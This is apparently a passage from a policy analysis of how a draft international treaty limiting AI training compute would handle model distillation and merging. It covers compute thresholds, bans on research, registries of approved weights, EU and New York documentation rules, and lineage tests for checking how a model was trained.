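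These are good reasons to control the largest training runs, but they apply poorly to distillation and merging, which need few chips once the teacher or parent models exist. Even so, distillation mainly spreads skills that a stronger model already has, so it would eventually have little left to spread if the coalition kept anyone from training stronger teachers. Merging could still combine existing skills, and reinforcement learning could improve some students further, but neither has produced gains as large as those from a new generation of large models.

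The treaty would therefore be better at limiting how capable the best models become than at keeping existing skills from spreading. It is meant to preserve access to current, safe AI applications. People could keep running open-weight models they had already downloaded, and could merge them or distill them into new models. This may be acceptable to someone worried mainly about superintelligence, but if the worry is biological weapons or hacking, much depends on what open-weight models can do when the treaty starts.

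Anthropic's disclosure undermines the treaty's limits less than New York's. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 100 times the treaty's upper limit, and 16 H100s would need almost 500 years to train one. The disclosure does weaken the assumption that capability will keep depending on the largest runs. In the LessWrong post, backslashN calls it bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors.

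### Cheaper training and restricted research

Scher and colleagues accept that limits on computing become less effective as methods improve. They use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a skill that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² FLOP after a little over four years, since 3⁴·² ≈ 100. The coalition would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

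Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. They think a future method that made much better use of fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement. DeepSeek's distillation isn't such a method, because the students' large gains depended on a strong teacher.

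The draft treaty would restrict research as well as computing. The coalition would prohibit work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing narrow uses such as self-driving cars. For approved training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

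The list could settle some cases directly. The coalition could approve ordinary fine-tuning but leave out distillation from models above a certain size, or require a developer to name every teacher and parent model. But inspectors would check the list only for monitored runs, and all four models in the table fall below the monitored range. For smaller runs, the coalition would have to rely on the general ban on research.

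That ban would probably slow the search for better ways to distil and merge. But it can't withdraw the free merging software people already have, or the recipes DeepSeek and the Thai team have published. Scher and colleagues also expect enforcement to be manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Far more people can follow a published recipe for merging two models, so interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would be less effective here.

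### Checking how a model was made

Rules that depend on a model's training need a way to establish how it was trained. The draft treaty's inspectors would start by working out whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. This distinction works well for large training runs but not for distillation and merging, which could both look like ordinary use of a model. In distillation, a teacher that writes a million solutions is an existing model answering questions. An evolutionary search for a good merge also spends nearly all its computing on answering questions.

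Inspectors could detect more by checking which weights a facility runs. Every merge and every fine-tuning run produces new weights, so the file's digital fingerprint would no longer match any approved model. A rule allowing monitored chips to run only registered weights would expose an unregistered merge even if inspectors had missed its creation. It would also ensure that the facility was using the model they had tested. It wouldn't reveal whether the new model was dangerous, and it wouldn't apply to private computers outside the monitored facilities.

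Tracing distillation requires records of training data as well as weights, because a student model's weights can reveal its base model but not its teacher. EU providers must keep up-to-date documentation of how they trained and tested a model, show it to authorities on request, and publish a summary of the training data. Most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement but not from the public summary. People who modify a model without becoming its provider have neither duty. Those who become providers because their modification meets the one-third test can limit the documentation to that modification, which would still show which teacher's answers they had added.

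The first version of New York's act required large developers to keep records of their tests for as long as a frontier model was in use and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Such records could show whether a later model had a skill that its teacher or parent lacked when inspected. The amended act requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. The largest developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial.

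A developer's own records may be unreliable. Inspectors could use lineage tests to check its account of a merge against the weights, at least when they already have the likely parent models. For distillation, the teacher's provider may have logs of the questions and answers, which an authority could compare with the student's declared training data. This check wouldn't work if the developer ran an open-weight teacher on its own machines.
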